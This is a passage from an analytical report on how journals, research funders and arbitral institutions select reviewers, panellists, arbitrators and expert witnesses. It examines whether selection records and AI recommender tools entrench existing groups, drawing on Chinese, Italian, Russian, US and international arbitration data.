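TaxoReview does not need past assignments as training data, so editors' earlier choices do not directly shape its scores. Like the system for astronomy and physics, it still depends on publications, so successor feedback can continue through decisions about which papers to accept. Neither system can predict whether a person will agree to review or will do it well. A conference could ask candidates for a trial review, as ICML did with its students, although established researchers may be less willing than students to write one.

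## Journal and funder records on who gets to review

Each conference experiment covered a single round, but journals and funders have years of records on who reviewed and who succeeded. Researchers can use these records to test for successor feedback. This feedback can keep a group in place only if the group does more than its share of the reviewing and a different set of reviewers would have chosen different winners.

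### How concentrated reviewing is

According to a *Nature* article quoted in *AI Peer Reviewers Unleashed to Ease Publishing Grind* (Price, 2018), just 20% of scientists do most of the peer reviewing. The figure doesn't show who those scientists are, and it isn't evidence of a feedback loop on its own, because some people publish more, receive more requests or are more willing to accept them.

In *Connections and Scientific Grants*, Hu and Huang (2022) collected the names of 9,023 people who served on grant panels from 2014 to 2020 at the National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC), the country's largest funder of basic research. Only 12.4% were women. The 116 top-tier universities supplied 57% of the panellists, or about 44 each, while more than 1,000 other universities supplied 18%, or fewer than two each.

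These shares barely changed in seven years. Either entrenchment or an NSFC policy of balancing its panels the same way every year could explain that. Top-tier universities also employ more of the researchers who would qualify. Hu and Huang could not tell whether the NSFC overlooked anyone, because they had no data on the pool from which it picks its panels.

One pattern does resemble successor feedback. Earlier panels had helped choose the holders of the NSFC's distinguished young scholar grant, the most prestigious honour for Chinese scientists under 45. About three quarters of these holders sat on a panel during those years, and they made up 31% of all panellists.

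Italy periodically assesses its universities' research. *Is the Panel Fair?* (Baccini and Re, 2024) compares three successive assessment panels for economics, statistics and business. The government's evaluation agency appointed the first two directly and drew the third by lot. Members of the appointed panels had far more links to one another than members of the panel drawn by lot. These links included joint papers, journals in which both members had published, and shared ties to universities, research centres and newspapers.

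A panel can satisfy rules on gender, affiliation and geography and still come largely from one school of thought. Baccini and Re conclude that the results of the first two assessments were unfair as well, but they measured the links among panellists, not the marks the panels gave. Only one panel was drawn by lot, so some of the gap may also be due to chance.

### Whether other reviewers would choose other winners

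*PLOS ONE* asks reviewers to judge only whether a paper is scientifically valid, which should limit the influence of personal taste. Teplitskiy, Acuna and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Structure of Consensus in Scientific Review*, examined the journal's reviews of 7,981 neuroscience manuscripts from 2011 and 2012. They counted the co-authorship steps between reviewer and author: a co-author is one step away, and a co-author's co-author is two. For each step closer, the reviewer's score was about 0.11 points higher on a scale from 1 (reject) to 4 (accept).

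Reviewers two steps away in the co-authorship network also gave higher scores than those further off, though neither group had much to gain. Nepotism could explain favours for co-authors, but it does not easily explain this pattern. Teplitskiy and colleagues think that people close together in the network tend to share views on contested methods and assumptions. If so, a journal that bars only co-authors from reviewing leaves much of the preference in place. The records contain no separate measure of quality, so the close reviewers may have been too generous or the distant ones too strict.

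Software that matches reviewers by similarity score could strengthen this preference. Teplitskiy and colleagues cite a study of millions of biomedical papers in which similar preferences in method best predicted who worked together, so a reviewer who ranks high on similarity may also be close to the author in the network.

The evidence on gender is less consistent. Baccini and Re cite a Dutch study by Van den Brink (2010), which found that having more women on appointment committees led to more women becoming full professors. In a Swedish fellowship competition, Wennerås and Wold (1997) found that reviewers favoured men and also applicants from their own institution. A study of a later round again found an advantage for applicants who shared an institution with a reviewer, but subsequent research has not consistently confirmed the disadvantage for women.

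Hu and Huang come closer to establishing cause. Researchers apply to the NSFC in March, and outside experts review the applications by correspondence. About 30% go on to a panel, which meets in July or August and funds roughly three quarters of them. The NSFC chooses the panel only days before it meets and bars anyone from serving on the same panel for more than two years in a row. Applicants therefore cannot time their applications for a year when a friend is on the panel.

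Hu and Huang looked at people who had previously shared an NSFC grant with a panellist. They compared the grants these people won when the panellist was serving with those they won when the panellist was not.

| Past collaborators of the panellist | Extra grants when the panellist serves |
|---|---|
| All | 11% |
| Shared two or more earlier grants | 18% |
| Shared one earlier grant | 8% |
| Work at the same institution | 13% |
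| Work elsewhere | 9% |

Panellists had almost no advantage for types of grant they were not judging, and none in the years before and after. The advantage amounts to about one extra grant for every 29 panel appointments.

Hu and Huang's best-known figure is much larger. They estimate that an institution wins 4.5 more grants a year in a given field and grant type when one of its researchers is on the panel, which more than doubles the usual number. This is hard to reconcile with the first comparison, in which a panellist's collaborators at the same institution gained only 0.02 grants. Nearly all of the 4.5 would have to go to colleagues who had never shared a grant with the panellist, even though closer ties seem to bring larger gains in the table. The estimate for institutions probably still includes some of the difference between strong and weak departments, so 11% is the safer figure.

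### Expertise or favouritism

A panellist may support a former collaborator because they know more about that person's work, and this knowledge can help a grant panel predict what the applicant will achieve. Teplitskiy and colleagues describe a study by Li (2017) of the US National Institutes of Health, where an applicant's chance of a grant rose by 2.2% for each additional permanent panel member who had cited the applicant's work. A member who cites an applicant probably understands the subject and may also like the approach, so the effect could reflect expertise, bias or both.

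Editors' contacts seem to have helped some economics journals. Laband and Piette (1994) found that articles received about four more citations on average if the author and the editor shared an employer or had doctorates from the same university. Editors may have used their connections to find good papers before rival journals did.

Winners' later performance can help separate the two explanations. If panellists use inside knowledge to recognise good work, the winners they know should do at least as well as other winners. In China, the winners they knew did somewhat worse. They published 9% fewer first-author papers from their grants, and those papers had 15% fewer citations, though total papers and citations did not clearly differ. Their first-author papers from before the grant were also less cited. This suggests favouritism, although Hu and Huang could link only about a quarter of the grants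 to published papers.

Excluding everyone close to an applicant would remove knowledge along with bias. Teplitskiy and colleagues instead recommend recruiting reviewers from several professional networks, which would let a funder keep a reviewer who knows the applicant's specialty well.

An 11% advantage is too small to keep a majority in place by itself. Suppose groups A and B have the same number of applicants, equally good, and A holds 80% of the panel places. If 80% of A's applicants and 20% of B's have a former collaborator on the panel as a result, A wins about 52% of the grants. A new panel drawn at random from the winners would also be about 52% A, so A would lose most of its lead in one change of panel.

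Shared schools of thought could last longer, as they do in Siniscalchi and Veronesi's model. A funder that recruits panellists by seniority or prizes would also slow the change, because a prize awarded by an earlier panel stays on the winner's CV.

### Three funders that use software to find reviewers

*Nature* reported in a 2019 headline that AI was selecting grant reviewers in China. Staff of the medical department at the National Natural Science Foundation of China describe a 2020 pilot in *科学基金同行评议智能指派的实践探索* (Dou, Li and colleagues, 2021). The Russian Science Foundation has published an account of its system, and Route Fifty's *Risk reduction for grants management* describes a tool that the US National Science Foundation was using by 2019.

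| | NSFC pilot | Russian Science Foundation | US NSF |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the software reads | Applications and reviewers' profiles, with priority for higher academic standing | Subject codes, keywords, employers, competing applications and workload | Research proposals, publications and outside data |
| Who decides | The software assigns reviewers | The software invites reviewers, unless a panel chair prefers to choose | Staff choose from a list |
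| What the funder measured | Familiarity with the topic, refusals and number of reviewers | Scores, refusals and objections | Use by staff (about 40%) |
| Reported makeup of the reviewers | None | Russian and international totals | None |

None of the three accounts compares the makeup of the reviewers before and after the software arrived.

The Russian foundation wanted to save its panel chairs time and limit their power. In six years they had assigned about 250,000 reviews, or 12 per chair every working day, and about 40% of the invitations produced no review. A chair who disliked an applicant's hypothesis could also send the proposal to reviewers known to be harsh. The software first finds 50 to 100 candidates who have no conflicts of interest and can take on more work. It then ranks them by how well their interests match the proposal and how busy they are. Considering workload should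 spread the reviewing more widely, which weakens record feedback.

The foundation reports that reviewers chosen by software gave similar scores to those chosen by chairs and disagreed with one another somewhat less, and it concludes that the quality of reviewing did not suffer. But similar scores don't prove that the reviews were equally good, and reviewers may disagree less because they think alike. The foundation's main unsolved problem is the size of its pool, which has just over 5,000 Russian and 1,500 international reviewers, not all of them active. To enlarge it, the foundation invites the leaders of projects it has funded. Because earlier reviewers influenced which projects were funded, they also help to decide who joins the pool, whether software or chairs then choose from it.

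The American tool searches publications and the proposals researchers have sent to the NSF. If it includes unsuccessful proposals, applying for a grant may be enough to get onto a list of potential reviewers, and the pool would depend less on earlier reviewers' decisions than the Russian pool does.

### What the Chinese pilot measured

The NSFC's database holds more than 250,000 experts. *Practice and Some Thoughts on a New Peer Reviewer Recommended Mechanism* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2020) describes how staff usually choose among them. A programme director, the official in charge of a field, groups similar applications, has a computer match each group with experts and makes the final selection by hand. Fewer than 500 staff handled over 250,000 applications in 2019. Staff have to change posts after six years, so a director may be new to the field.

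Having scientists select the reviewers did not solve the problem. When the NSFC's chemistry department asked three respected theoretical chemists to select reviewers for 164 applications, they took a day and a half, as long as a single programme director would have needed, and were unsure about some of their choices.

In the medical pilot, software assigned the reviewers for young researchers' applications in five fields, while staff chose them in three others.

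| | Software | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 4,354 | 3,352 |
| Reviewers | 1,176 | 655 |
| Reviews per reviewer | 11.1 | 15.4 |
| Reviews by people who called themselves familiar with the topic | 78.3% | 75.1% |
| Reviews declined | 1.3% | 2.0% |

The small gain in familiarity may come from the choice of fields. Among the five software fields, familiarity ranged from 70.2% in eye medicine to 80.7% in respiratory medicine, a much wider gap than the one between the two methods. The difference in workload is more convincing, because reviewers averaged about 11 reviews in every software field and between 14 and 16 in every staff field. The software probably spread the work over more people.

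Those people may still have been the same kind of reviewers, because the algorithm gave priority to experts of higher academic standing. If that standing rests on earlier grants and prizes, the algorithm repeats past selections. Dou and colleagues argue that the software protects fairness by keeping staff from steering individual assignments. A breakdown of the reviewers by gender, region and institution would have shown whether the software also changed who reviews.

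The system has since become routine in at least one field. He and Yu (2025) write in *Review of Project Applications and Funding in the 2024 NSFC Astronomy Discipline* that the astronomy staff mainly use it to select reviewers and that the staff consider the experts' region and age. The paper reports the age and gender of applicants and grant winners, but not of reviewers.

### Points for reviewers

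The NSFC also began to score its reviewers in 2020. A presentation from its policy office, Yu (2019), *“负责任、讲信誉、计贡献”评审机制改革政策解读*, sets out what the scheme records:

- carelessness and misconduct, such as sending comments about the wrong application or lobbying for a friend
- how often the funding decision followed the reviewer's recommendation
- how applicants rate the review

Results from three or more years form a lasting record of each reviewer's reputation. During the pilot, the NSFC only collected the data, but it planned to suspend reviewers for repeated minor breaches and to exclude them for longer after serious ones. One of the scheme's aims was to prepare for AI-assisted review.

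The scheme now covers most types of grant, according to *National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC)*, a case study published by DORA, an initiative to reform research assessment. DORA adapted it from *GRC Responsible Research Assessment Case Studies* (2025), a collection by the Global Research Council, an association of funders. The funders wrote these studies about themselves, and the council did not assess whether the practices worked.

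*信息科学部RCC评审机制试点工作实践与思考* (Tang, Song and colleagues, 2022), written by staff of the NSFC's information sciences department, reports that the number of late reviews in one division fell by about 70% from 2020 to 2021. Reviewers therefore seem to have become more punctual. Applicants' ratings of the reviews are problematic, because 77% of those who won funding called the reviews very helpful, compared with 38% of those who did not.

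Suppose two reviewers write equally good reports, but 40% of the first reviewer's applicants win funding and only 10% of the second's do. At the rates in Tang and colleagues' data, 53% of the first reviewer's applicants would give that reviewer the top rating, compared with 42% of the second's.

A reviewer's agreement with the final decision is also a poor measure, because it favors reviewers who recommend rejection when few applications succeed. In 2024, the NSFC funded 14.6% of astronomy applications to its General Program, the standard grant. A reviewer who recommended rejecting all of them would have agreed with about 85% of the decisions. In one division of the information sciences department, only 15% of reviewers agreed with 90% or more of the decisions in 2021.

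The department also calculated how far each reviewer's marks were from the average for the same applications. Staff looked into the three people in that division who differed most and decided that they simply held different scholarly views. Software that used this measure without such a check would treat them as bad reviewers. If it then gave them less work, the panel would gradually fill with people who agree with the majority.

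### Why before-and-after records are not enough

Suppose the share of women among a funder's reviewers rises from 12% to 15% in the five years after it introduces software. If women's share of the people qualified to review rose from 12% to 16% over the same period, the software may have held women back, even though the funder might credit it with the increase.

Comparing reviewers at China's NSFC in 2019 and 2024 would mix the effect of the software with that of several other changes. The NSFC started scoring reviewers in the year of the medical pilot. Staff had also just updated the database of experts, and Dou and colleagues attribute most of the system's speed and accuracy to that work. In 2024, General Program applications rose by 48.8%, which greatly increased the need for reviews.

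Fields without the software can serve as a comparison group. If women's share of reviewers rose by three percentage points in the five fields that use the software and by four in the three where staff choose reviewers, the software would appear to have left the share one point lower than it would otherwise have been. This assumes that the share would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the software. Having software choose reviewers for a random half of the applications in each field, and staff for the rest, would avoid that assumption.

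The funder would also need to save a list of everyone eligible to review each year, because records of completed reviews leave out the people it never chose. To measure successor feedback, it would have to follow the applicants for years and compare how many from each half became reviewers and which groups they came from.

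## Arbitrators and expert witnesses in market records and case reports

In arbitration, a private alternative to court, the two sides usually help to choose their arbitrator, whereas grant applicants have no say in who reviews them. The arbitrator's award is binding and rarely open to appeal, so each side wants someone who is likely to agree with it. One side, both sides, or the institution that runs the case may use a recommender, and its effects depend on who uses it.

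### How arbitrators get their cases

In a dispute with three arbitrators, each side normally nominates one. Either those two arbitrators, the parties or the institution then choose the third, who presides. If there is only one arbitrator and the parties can't agree on who it should be, the institution appoints someone. The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC, 2026), which administers disputes worldwide, reports that in 2025 parties chose 58% of its arbitrators, fellow arbitrators chose 15% and its own court chose 27%.

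The American Arbitration Association (AAA) and its division for cross-border cases, the International Centre for Dispute Resolution (ICDR), use lists to appoint arbitrators. *A Human in the Loop* (Heep, Alvarez and colleagues, 2026) explains that the institution selects names from its roster, sends the parties the candidates' CVs and appoints according to the parties' rankings. Many list systems also let each side strike some names.

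Most commercial awards are confidential, so lawyers often cannot read a candidate's earlier decisions and instead rely on knowing that other parties have appointed the person. Pilawa (2019), in *Sifting Through the Arbitrators for the Woman, the Minority, the Newcomer*, argues that a lawyer's duty to give the client the best chance of winning favours a familiar name with a track record. Even a lawyer who wants more newcomers on tribunals may not want to risk appointing one in a client's case.

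A long list of appointments can also look like stronger evidence than it is. If the later firms chose Adams because the earlier ones had, her nine appointments are not independent assessments, and the later ones add little to what the first firm knew.

Parties do not always want the most experienced arbitrator. Esnou (2025), in *Selecting an Arbitrator in the Age of AI*, reports that practitioners on a panel sometimes preferred a less established, "hungrier" arbitrator, who may put more time into the case. They still wanted someone who had already issued a few awards.

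### What the figures on newcomers measure

Several institutions publish figures on first-time or repeat appointments, but they count different things. The table covers the ICC, the SCC Arbitration Institute in Stockholm, the London Court of International Arbitration (LCIA) and ICSID, the World Bank's centre for disputes between foreign investors and states. The figures for the last three come from the SCC Arbitration Institute's *Progress, parity and perspective* (2026), Clifford Chance's *LCIA publishes 2024 annual casework report* (2025) and HSF Kramer's *ICSID caseload statistics 2026* (2026).

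| Institution and period | Reported figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| ICC, 2025 | 28% of appointments are repeats | A person's second and later appointments within the year |
| SCC, 2020–2024 | 62% of arbitrators served once | Appointments within the five years |
| LCIA, 2024 | 72 of 318 arbitrators were new | First appointment ever at the LCIA |
| ICSID, year to June 2026 | 8% of appointments were first-time | First appointment ever at ICSID |

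The ICC calls the other 72% of its appointments "single", but this figure is the number of people appointed (998) divided by the number of appointments (1,386). It therefore includes the first appointment of everyone who had several that year, as well as veterans who got only one ICC case in 2025. The repeat share has still fallen, from 34% in 2020 to 28% in 2025. The ICC's court normally waits 12 months before appointing the same person again, but this rule covers only the court's own appointments.

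In Stockholm, 436 people shared 1,107 appointments over five years. The 62% who served once had about a quarter of the appointments. About 17 people served ten or more times, one of them 40 times, so this group must have had at least a sixth of the total. Parties made 33 of that person's 40 appointments. The institute itself chose nobody more than eight times.

The share of appointments that go to first-timers is the best of these measures of how open a market is. Everyone who serves has exactly one first appointment, so in a market of stable size this share is one divided by the average number of appointments in a career. A share of 13% means careers average about eight appointments, and a share of 8% means they average 12 or 13.

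In 2024, 72 newcomers accounted for about 16% of the 455 appointments at the LCIA. Reynolds and Melendez's *AI arbitrator selection tools and diversity on arbitral panels* gives 17% for 2017 and 13% for 2018, so the share shows no clear trend. The 2024 report was still the LCIA's latest in mid-2026, according to the law firm Stewarts.

The share of ICSID appointments that went to newcomers fell from 13% in the year to June 2025 to 8% in the year to June 2026. ICSID counted 240 appointments in calendar 2025. At that volume, the number of newcomers would fall from about 31 a year to 19, a drop small enough that chance could explain much of it. A newcomer to ICSID may already have long experience in commercial arbitration.

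None of these institutions reports who was available and equally able but received no appointment. The figures therefore measure concentration, not entrenchment.

### Women and regions

Women's share of appointments roughly doubled from 12.8% in 2015 to 25.3% in 2024, according to the International Council for Commercial Arbitration (ICCA, 2026), which used data from arbitral institutions, law firms and other bodies. At every institution in the table, parties choose women much less often than the institution does. The ICSID row is calculated from HSF Kramer's *ICSID caseload statistics* (2025), in which claimants and respondents together chose 15 women and 95 men.

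| Women's share of appointments | Made by parties | Made by institutions |
|---|---|---|
| ICC, 2025 | 23% | 45% |
| SCC, 2020–2024 | 26% | 51% |
| ICSID, year to June 2025 | 14% | 43% |
| ICCA's data, 2024 | 21% | 38% |

Parties make most of the appointments, so institutions can do little more on their own to raise the share of women. If the ICC's court had chosen women for half of its appointments in 2025, women's overall share would have risen from 29.6% to 31%. It would have been 42% if parties had chosen women as often as the court did.

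Some of the gap may come from seniority. Parties in Stockholm chose arbitrators with a median age of 55, compared with 47 for the institute's own choices. The median woman was eight years younger than the median man. A party that looked only at experience would therefore choose fewer women, even with no preference about gender, and so would a recommender that ranked by experience. Parties and institutions also fill different posts. The Stockholm institute appoints about 70% of sole arbitrators, whereas parties mostly choose one member of a panel.

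The share of women among appointees can also rise because a few women are appointed repeatedly. ICCA found that 40.7% of women's appointments at the institutions that reported this were repeats. The arbitrator with 40 appointments in Stockholm is a woman, and she accounts for about a tenth of women's appointments there. The ICDR has a 30% diversity goal covering gender, race and ethnicity, but such a goal could be met with the same people each time. A goal for the names on a list also does not bind the parties who choose from it.

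Regional gaps are wide, though harder to interpret. People from North and West Europe received 45% of ICC appointments in 2025, while 29% of parties came from there. But 48% of cases had their legal seat in that region, and parties may want an arbitrator who knows the law of the seat. At ICSID, Sub-Saharan African states were respondents in 20% of new cases in the year to June 2026, but Sub-Saharan Africans received only 3% of appointments. For Eastern Europe and Central Asia, the figures were 20% and 2%. ICSID's rules limit the appointment of nationals of the states in dispute, which explains some of the difference in a single case. But the rules do not exclude people from neighbouring countries.

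### When only one side knows the arbitrators

Most American brokerage contracts require customers to take disputes to arbitration run by the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry's own regulator. FINRA's computer draws the lists of candidates at random, so past appointments do not affect who appears on a list. *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2025), a study of 4,699 disputes from 1998 to 2019, nevertheless found that the arbitrators chosen from these lists tend to favour the industry.

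A FINRA case with three arbitrators has three lists, traditionally of ten names each. From 2007, each side could strike four names per list and then ranked the rest, and the person with the best combined ranking was appointed. In 2017, FINRA lengthened the lists of public arbitrators, who have no recent ties to the industry, to 15 names and allowed each side six strikes. The roster has more than 7,000 people, and FINRA pays them only for the cases they hear.

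Suppose the ten names on a list run from 1, the friendliest to consumers, to 10, the friendliest to brokerage firms. If both sides know this order, the firm strikes 1 to 4 and the consumer strikes 7 to 10, which leaves 5 and 6. If only the firm knows it, the firm still strikes 1 to 4, but the consumer strikes four names at random. The remaining names then come from 5 to 10, with an average position of 7.5. The firm's ranking of those names pushes the final choice higher still.

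Egan and colleagues measured how friendly each arbitrator was to the industry by comparing awards as a share of the amount claimed, after allowing for the allegations, the place and the year. An arbitrator one standard deviation friendlier to the industry awarded 14 percentage points less, or $33,600 less on the median claim of $240,000.

Industry-friendly arbitrators were 50% more likely to be chosen than consumer-friendly ones. If both sides were equally well informed, leaning either way would not improve an arbitrator's chances. Egan and colleagues had the complete random lists for 536 cases, so they could compare the arbitrators selected with those passed over in the same case. These comparisons showed that firms were better than consumers at eliminating unfavourable arbitrators. The advantage grew with a firm's experience of arbitration and shrank when the consumer had a lawyer who specialised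 in it. Some firms reportedly keep internal rankings of arbitrators for this purpose.

Earlier research on disputes between unions and employers found arbitrators to be nearly interchangeable. Both sides know which arbitrators to strike from the list of candidates, so an arbitrator who leans either way loses work. In consumer cases, only the firms reject arbitrators who lean against them, so the same competition for work pushes all arbitrators towards favouring the firms.

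Egan and colleagues build a model to estimate the size of this second effect. Each arbitrator has a view of what a fair award would be and can depart from it to improve their chances of selection, but dislikes doing so. An arbitrator who cared only about money would lean as far towards the industry as possible, because every rival would be doing the same. The researchers set the strength of the arbitrators' sense of fairness so that the model reproduces the real data.

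In the model, appointing arbitrators without asking either side would raise the average award by 8 percentage points of the amount claimed, or about $60,000. About 60% of the increase would come from removing firms' advantage in using strikes, and 40% from arbitrators no longer adapting to what firms want. The evidence for the effect of strikes is more direct. The estimate for arbitrators adapting depends on the model being right, because comparing arbitrators with one another cannot detect a shift they all share.

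The model also predicts that some popular reforms would backfire. Doubling arbitrators' pay would lower the average award by about $45,000, because a place on a panel would be worth more and arbitrators would try harder to please the firms. Giving each side more strikes would also lower awards, since only the firms know how to use them.

### Why it matters who has the recommender

Software that predicts how arbitrators will decide could give either side the knowledge that experienced firms already have. The table extends the example of the ten names.

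| Who can predict the awards | Average position of the person chosen | How arbitrators can get more work |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 5.5 | Leaning makes no difference |
| Both sides | 5.5 | By staying in the middle |
| Only the firm | Above 7.5 | By leaning towards firms |
| Only the consumer | Below 3.5 | By leaning towards consumers |

One consumer who buys a good prediction tool can strike arbitrators as skilfully as the firm, but still has to choose from arbitrators who have adapted to firms over the years. In the model of Egan and colleagues, that consumer would recover at most the 60% of the loss that comes from strikes. The rest would disappear only if so many consumers had the tool that leaning towards firms no longer helped arbitrators get appointed. A free tool for every claimant could therefore do much more than an expensive one for a few, while a tool sold mainly to large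 firms would worsen the imbalance.

Even a recommender run by the institution could learn the firms' preferences if its developers trained it on past appointments. Suppose half the pool is industry-friendly and these arbitrators are 50% more likely to be chosen than the others, so they receive 60% of appointments. If the software drew up each new list in the same proportions as the previous appointments, and the firms kept their advantage, that share would rise to 69% in the second round and 77% in the third. FINRA's random lists prevent this feedback loop, although firms can still use their strikes well.

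### What the existing tools use and how their makers tested them

AAA-ICDR (2024) announced AAAi Panelist Search, a tool that helps its case managers find suitable arbitrators and mediators on its roster. The managers use it alongside their usual searches when they draw up a list. In a second phase, planned for December 2024, parties in some cases would get a link to the tool to search and compare profiles themselves, so both sides would have the same recommender.

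The tool uses semantic search, which finds related ideas as well as exact words. According to Esnou, an ICDR official told the panel that the system scans CVs for expertise and would connect "energy" with "oil and gas" or "renewables". It also checks each arbitrator's conflicts of interest and current caseload. Considering caseload should spread the work, as it may have done at the Russian Science Foundation. But relying on CVs favours people who write detailed ones, which is easier for people with more cases to describe.

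Feng and Shen (2025), in *Selecting arbitrators by AI*, write that the AAA's tools also analyse arbitrators' past decisions and how quickly they work. Neither feature appears in AAA-ICDR's announcement. The difference matters because a search for expertise can find a newcomer who knows the subject, but an analysis of past decisions requires arbitrators to have already decided cases.

In the one test the announcement describes, which began in March 2024, a group of case managers compared the tool's suggestions with their own selections. AAA-ICDR reports that the two aligned closely. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *From Today to Tomorrow* adds that the tool reportedly cuts the time to prepare a list by up to 55%. Agreement with experienced staff is a reasonable check that the software works, but it penalizes a tool for suggesting good people the staff overlooked. Tests that compare reviewer software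 with editors' past choices have the same problem.

AAA-ICDR could make the trial more useful, without collecting new data, by counting how many people on the tool's lists and on the managers' own lists for the same cases had never had an AAA case. It could also compare the two sets of lists by gender and region. AAA-ICDR's slides list draft lists and diversity requirements among the opportunities for AI in its work, so it has a practical reason to make this comparison.

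Arbitrator Intelligence, which began as a research project at Penn State University, tried to collect the information that confidentiality hides. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, lawyers and parties spent about 15 minutes answering questions, online or by telephone, about an arbitrator they had appeared before. The company turned the answers into reports on individual arbitrators and gave contributors credit towards information they needed. Reynolds and Melendez say that its data included how much claimants tended to recover.

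Esnou calls Arbitrator Intelligence's service an AI-based tool, but in the company's FAQ "AI" stands for Arbitrator Intelligence, and the process described there is a survey. The company set out to share knowledge about new arbitrators, but it could report only on people who had already sat in a case. It closed the service in 2024 after reaching what Esnou calls a "financial and commercial ceiling". The ICDR collects similar feedback from parties and can suspend arbitrators whose ratings stay poor, which could be unfair if losing parties give lower ratings.

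Jus Mundi, a legal research company, offers a directory called Jus Connect. Its software extracts names, cases, industries and languages from published awards and court proceedings, and the company adds data from arbitral institutions. At the end of 2025, Jus Mundi was also developing a tool that would recommend people for a particular case. Such data contain little about an arbitrator whose awards all remain confidential, however many cases they have heard.

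### Whether software will widen the field

The 2020 essay *Don’t rage against the machine* makes the most optimistic case. It argues that parties and institutions both choose arbitrators badly because people have interests and biases, and that an AI could take the parties' wishes into account without letting them pick the arbitrator directly. Arbitrators would then be appointed on merit instead of connections, and tribunals would become more diverse. Arbitrators would also have no reason to write compromise awards or dissents to impress future clients. Feng and Shen add that software could track caseloads and steer work away from arbitrators who already have too much.

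Research on securities disputes supports part of the argument for using software to choose arbitrators. Arbitrators seem to respond to the people who choose them, and taking the choice away from the parties would remove the incentive to do so. But a lottery would remove it too. Software would do better than a lottery only if it matched expertise to cases well, and it would do worse if it learned from the parties' past choices.

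Reynolds and Melendez see a conflict between diversity and prediction. Developers can include diversity as an aim, or ignore personal characteristics and search for knowledge and languages. But to predict how a candidate will decide, the software needs a long track record, which newcomers don't have. Similarly, according to a post on Kluwer Arbitration Blog, people with more machine-readable information will probably have a systematic advantage, and consultants will probably emerge to help arbitrators improve their data.

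In the securities data, awards have a standard deviation of 60 percentage points of the amount claimed, while arbitrators typically differ from one another by about 14 points. An arbitrator's average award over *n* cases has a chance error of about 60/√*n* points, so it takes a record of about 18 cases to reduce the error to the size of the typical difference between arbitrators. Adjusting for the type of case would lower this number somewhat. But the arbitrator in an average case had heard only four consumer disputes, so even experienced arbitrators are hard to predict.

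Having no record may hurt or help a newcomer, depending on how the arbitrator is appointed. A prediction tool's most sensible estimate is that a newcomer will decide like the average arbitrator. A party that nominates its own arbitrator wants someone predictably favourable, so it will pass the newcomer over. When the parties strike names from a list, each side removes the people most likely to favour the other, so newcomers may remain, provided that lawyers do not strike unknown names out of caution.

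Heep and colleagues doubt that predictions would be reliable in international commercial cases. Institutions publish only a small selection of their awards, and an award by three arbitrators may be a compromise that none of them would have written alone. They also warn that software trained on historical appointments may reproduce the preference for senior Western men.

The appointment records cannot settle this disagreement. Women's share of appointments was rising for years before the AAA tried its tool, so the increase shows what institutions can achieve through deliberate choices rather than what AI can achieve. ICSID's falling share of newcomers is equally poor evidence against AI, because nothing connects it with a recommender. The records do show that parties prefer older arbitrators and repeatedly appoint the same people, and software trained on parties' choices would learn that pattern.

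*Who Picks the Arbitrator* (De Palo and Lespérance, 2026) describes a mock hearing at which Robert Mahari of Stanford's CodeX centre defended AI-assisted selection, on the condition that suppliers who claim their tools improve diversity or reduce repeat appointments demonstrate this against clear benchmarks. Without such testing, he argued, a system may present historical patterns as neutral results. Another speaker objected that parties may have good reasons for preferring a familiar arbitrator, such as the arbitrator's knowledge of a legal culture, and that correcting these preferences would weaken the consent on which arbitration rests.

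The mock tribunal decided that a person should always make the final appointment. It also said that this person must be free to add names the software did not suggest, and must explain in writing why they followed or rejected its ranking. These explanations would also show how often people accept the top name, which is the adoption rate in the simulations of feedback loops. Both organisers of the hearing have an interest in the result, because JAMS provides arbitrators and Jus Mundi sells search tools.

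### Expert witnesses

Parties to lawsuits and arbitrations also hire experts to give evidence on matters such as engineering or the value of a company. These experts advise the tribunal rather than decide the case, but a persuasive valuation can largely determine the size of an award.

In US federal courts, the side that calls an expert must show that the testimony rests on sufficient facts and reliable methods, or the judge can exclude it. Lawyers can look up these rulings in commercial databases such as Daubert Tracker. A lawyer choosing an expert can check whether judges have excluded the person before, and the other side can cite an old exclusion to argue for a new one, so one exclusion can make another more likely. The first exclusion may have had little to do with the expert's ability, for instance if a lawyer asked an engineer for a medical opinion.

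If all experts were equally good and each had a 5% chance of exclusion in every case, about 40% of them would have at least one exclusion after ten cases. A lawyer who rejected everyone with an exclusion would lose many good experts to bad luck. Ranking experts by the percentage of cases in which judges admitted them would penalize unlucky beginners, because someone excluded in their first case has a rate of 0%, while someone excluded once in 20 cases has a rate of 95%. If lawyers follow the ranking, the beginner never gets a second case to improve that rate. A recommender could reduce this problem by treating a short record as weak evidence and starting everyone near the average.

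These databases also have selective labels, because a judge rules only on experts whom somebody hired, and usually only when the other side objects. An expert with no exclusions may be excellent, may never have faced an objection, or may have hardly testified.

ICCA surveyed 65 expert witnesses in international arbitration for its 2026 report. The women tended to be earlier in their careers and were less likely to hold senior roles. The survey was small and covered a single point in time, so it cannot show whether past testimony causes the gap. ICCA recommends mentoring and joint testimony, in which a less experienced expert appears alongside an established one. Joint testimony would give newcomers a record before anyone has to rely on them alone, much as the trial review did for students at ICML.

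### The legal position

An arbitral award is valuable mainly because courts will enforce it. Under the New York Convention, the treaty on enforcing awards abroad, a court can refuse enforcement if the institution did not choose the tribunal in the way the parties agreed. If an institution lets software draft a list under its published rules, there is probably little risk of refusal. The risk is greater if the contract calls for the institution's own judgment and an official merely accepts the top-ranked name. At the mock hearing, one speaker asked who would be accountable for an appointment that an algorithm had largely determined.

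The European Union's AI Act places extra duties, including human oversight, on systems it classes as high-risk. Its list of these systems does not mention choosing arbitrators or expert witnesses. The entry on justice covers systems that help judges research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case, and similar uses in alternative dispute resolution, but finding an arbitrator is a different task. The entry on employment is a closer match because it covers recruiting or selecting people, and its heading includes access to self-employment. A tool that ranks freelance arbitrators or experts could arguably fall under it.

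The Act, as adopted in 2024, set August 2, 2026 as the starting date for these duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest. The general rule against decisions based solely on automated processing, which Heep and colleagues attribute to the Act, comes from the EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, and has applied since 2018. It protects people from such decisions when they have legal or similarly significant effects on them, so an arbitrator whom software removed from a roster without human involvement might be able to rely on it. An arbitrator who ranked eleventh when the software listed only the top ten would have a much weaker case, especially if a case manager had looked at the list.

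## Graders and raters chosen for agreeing with earlier judgments

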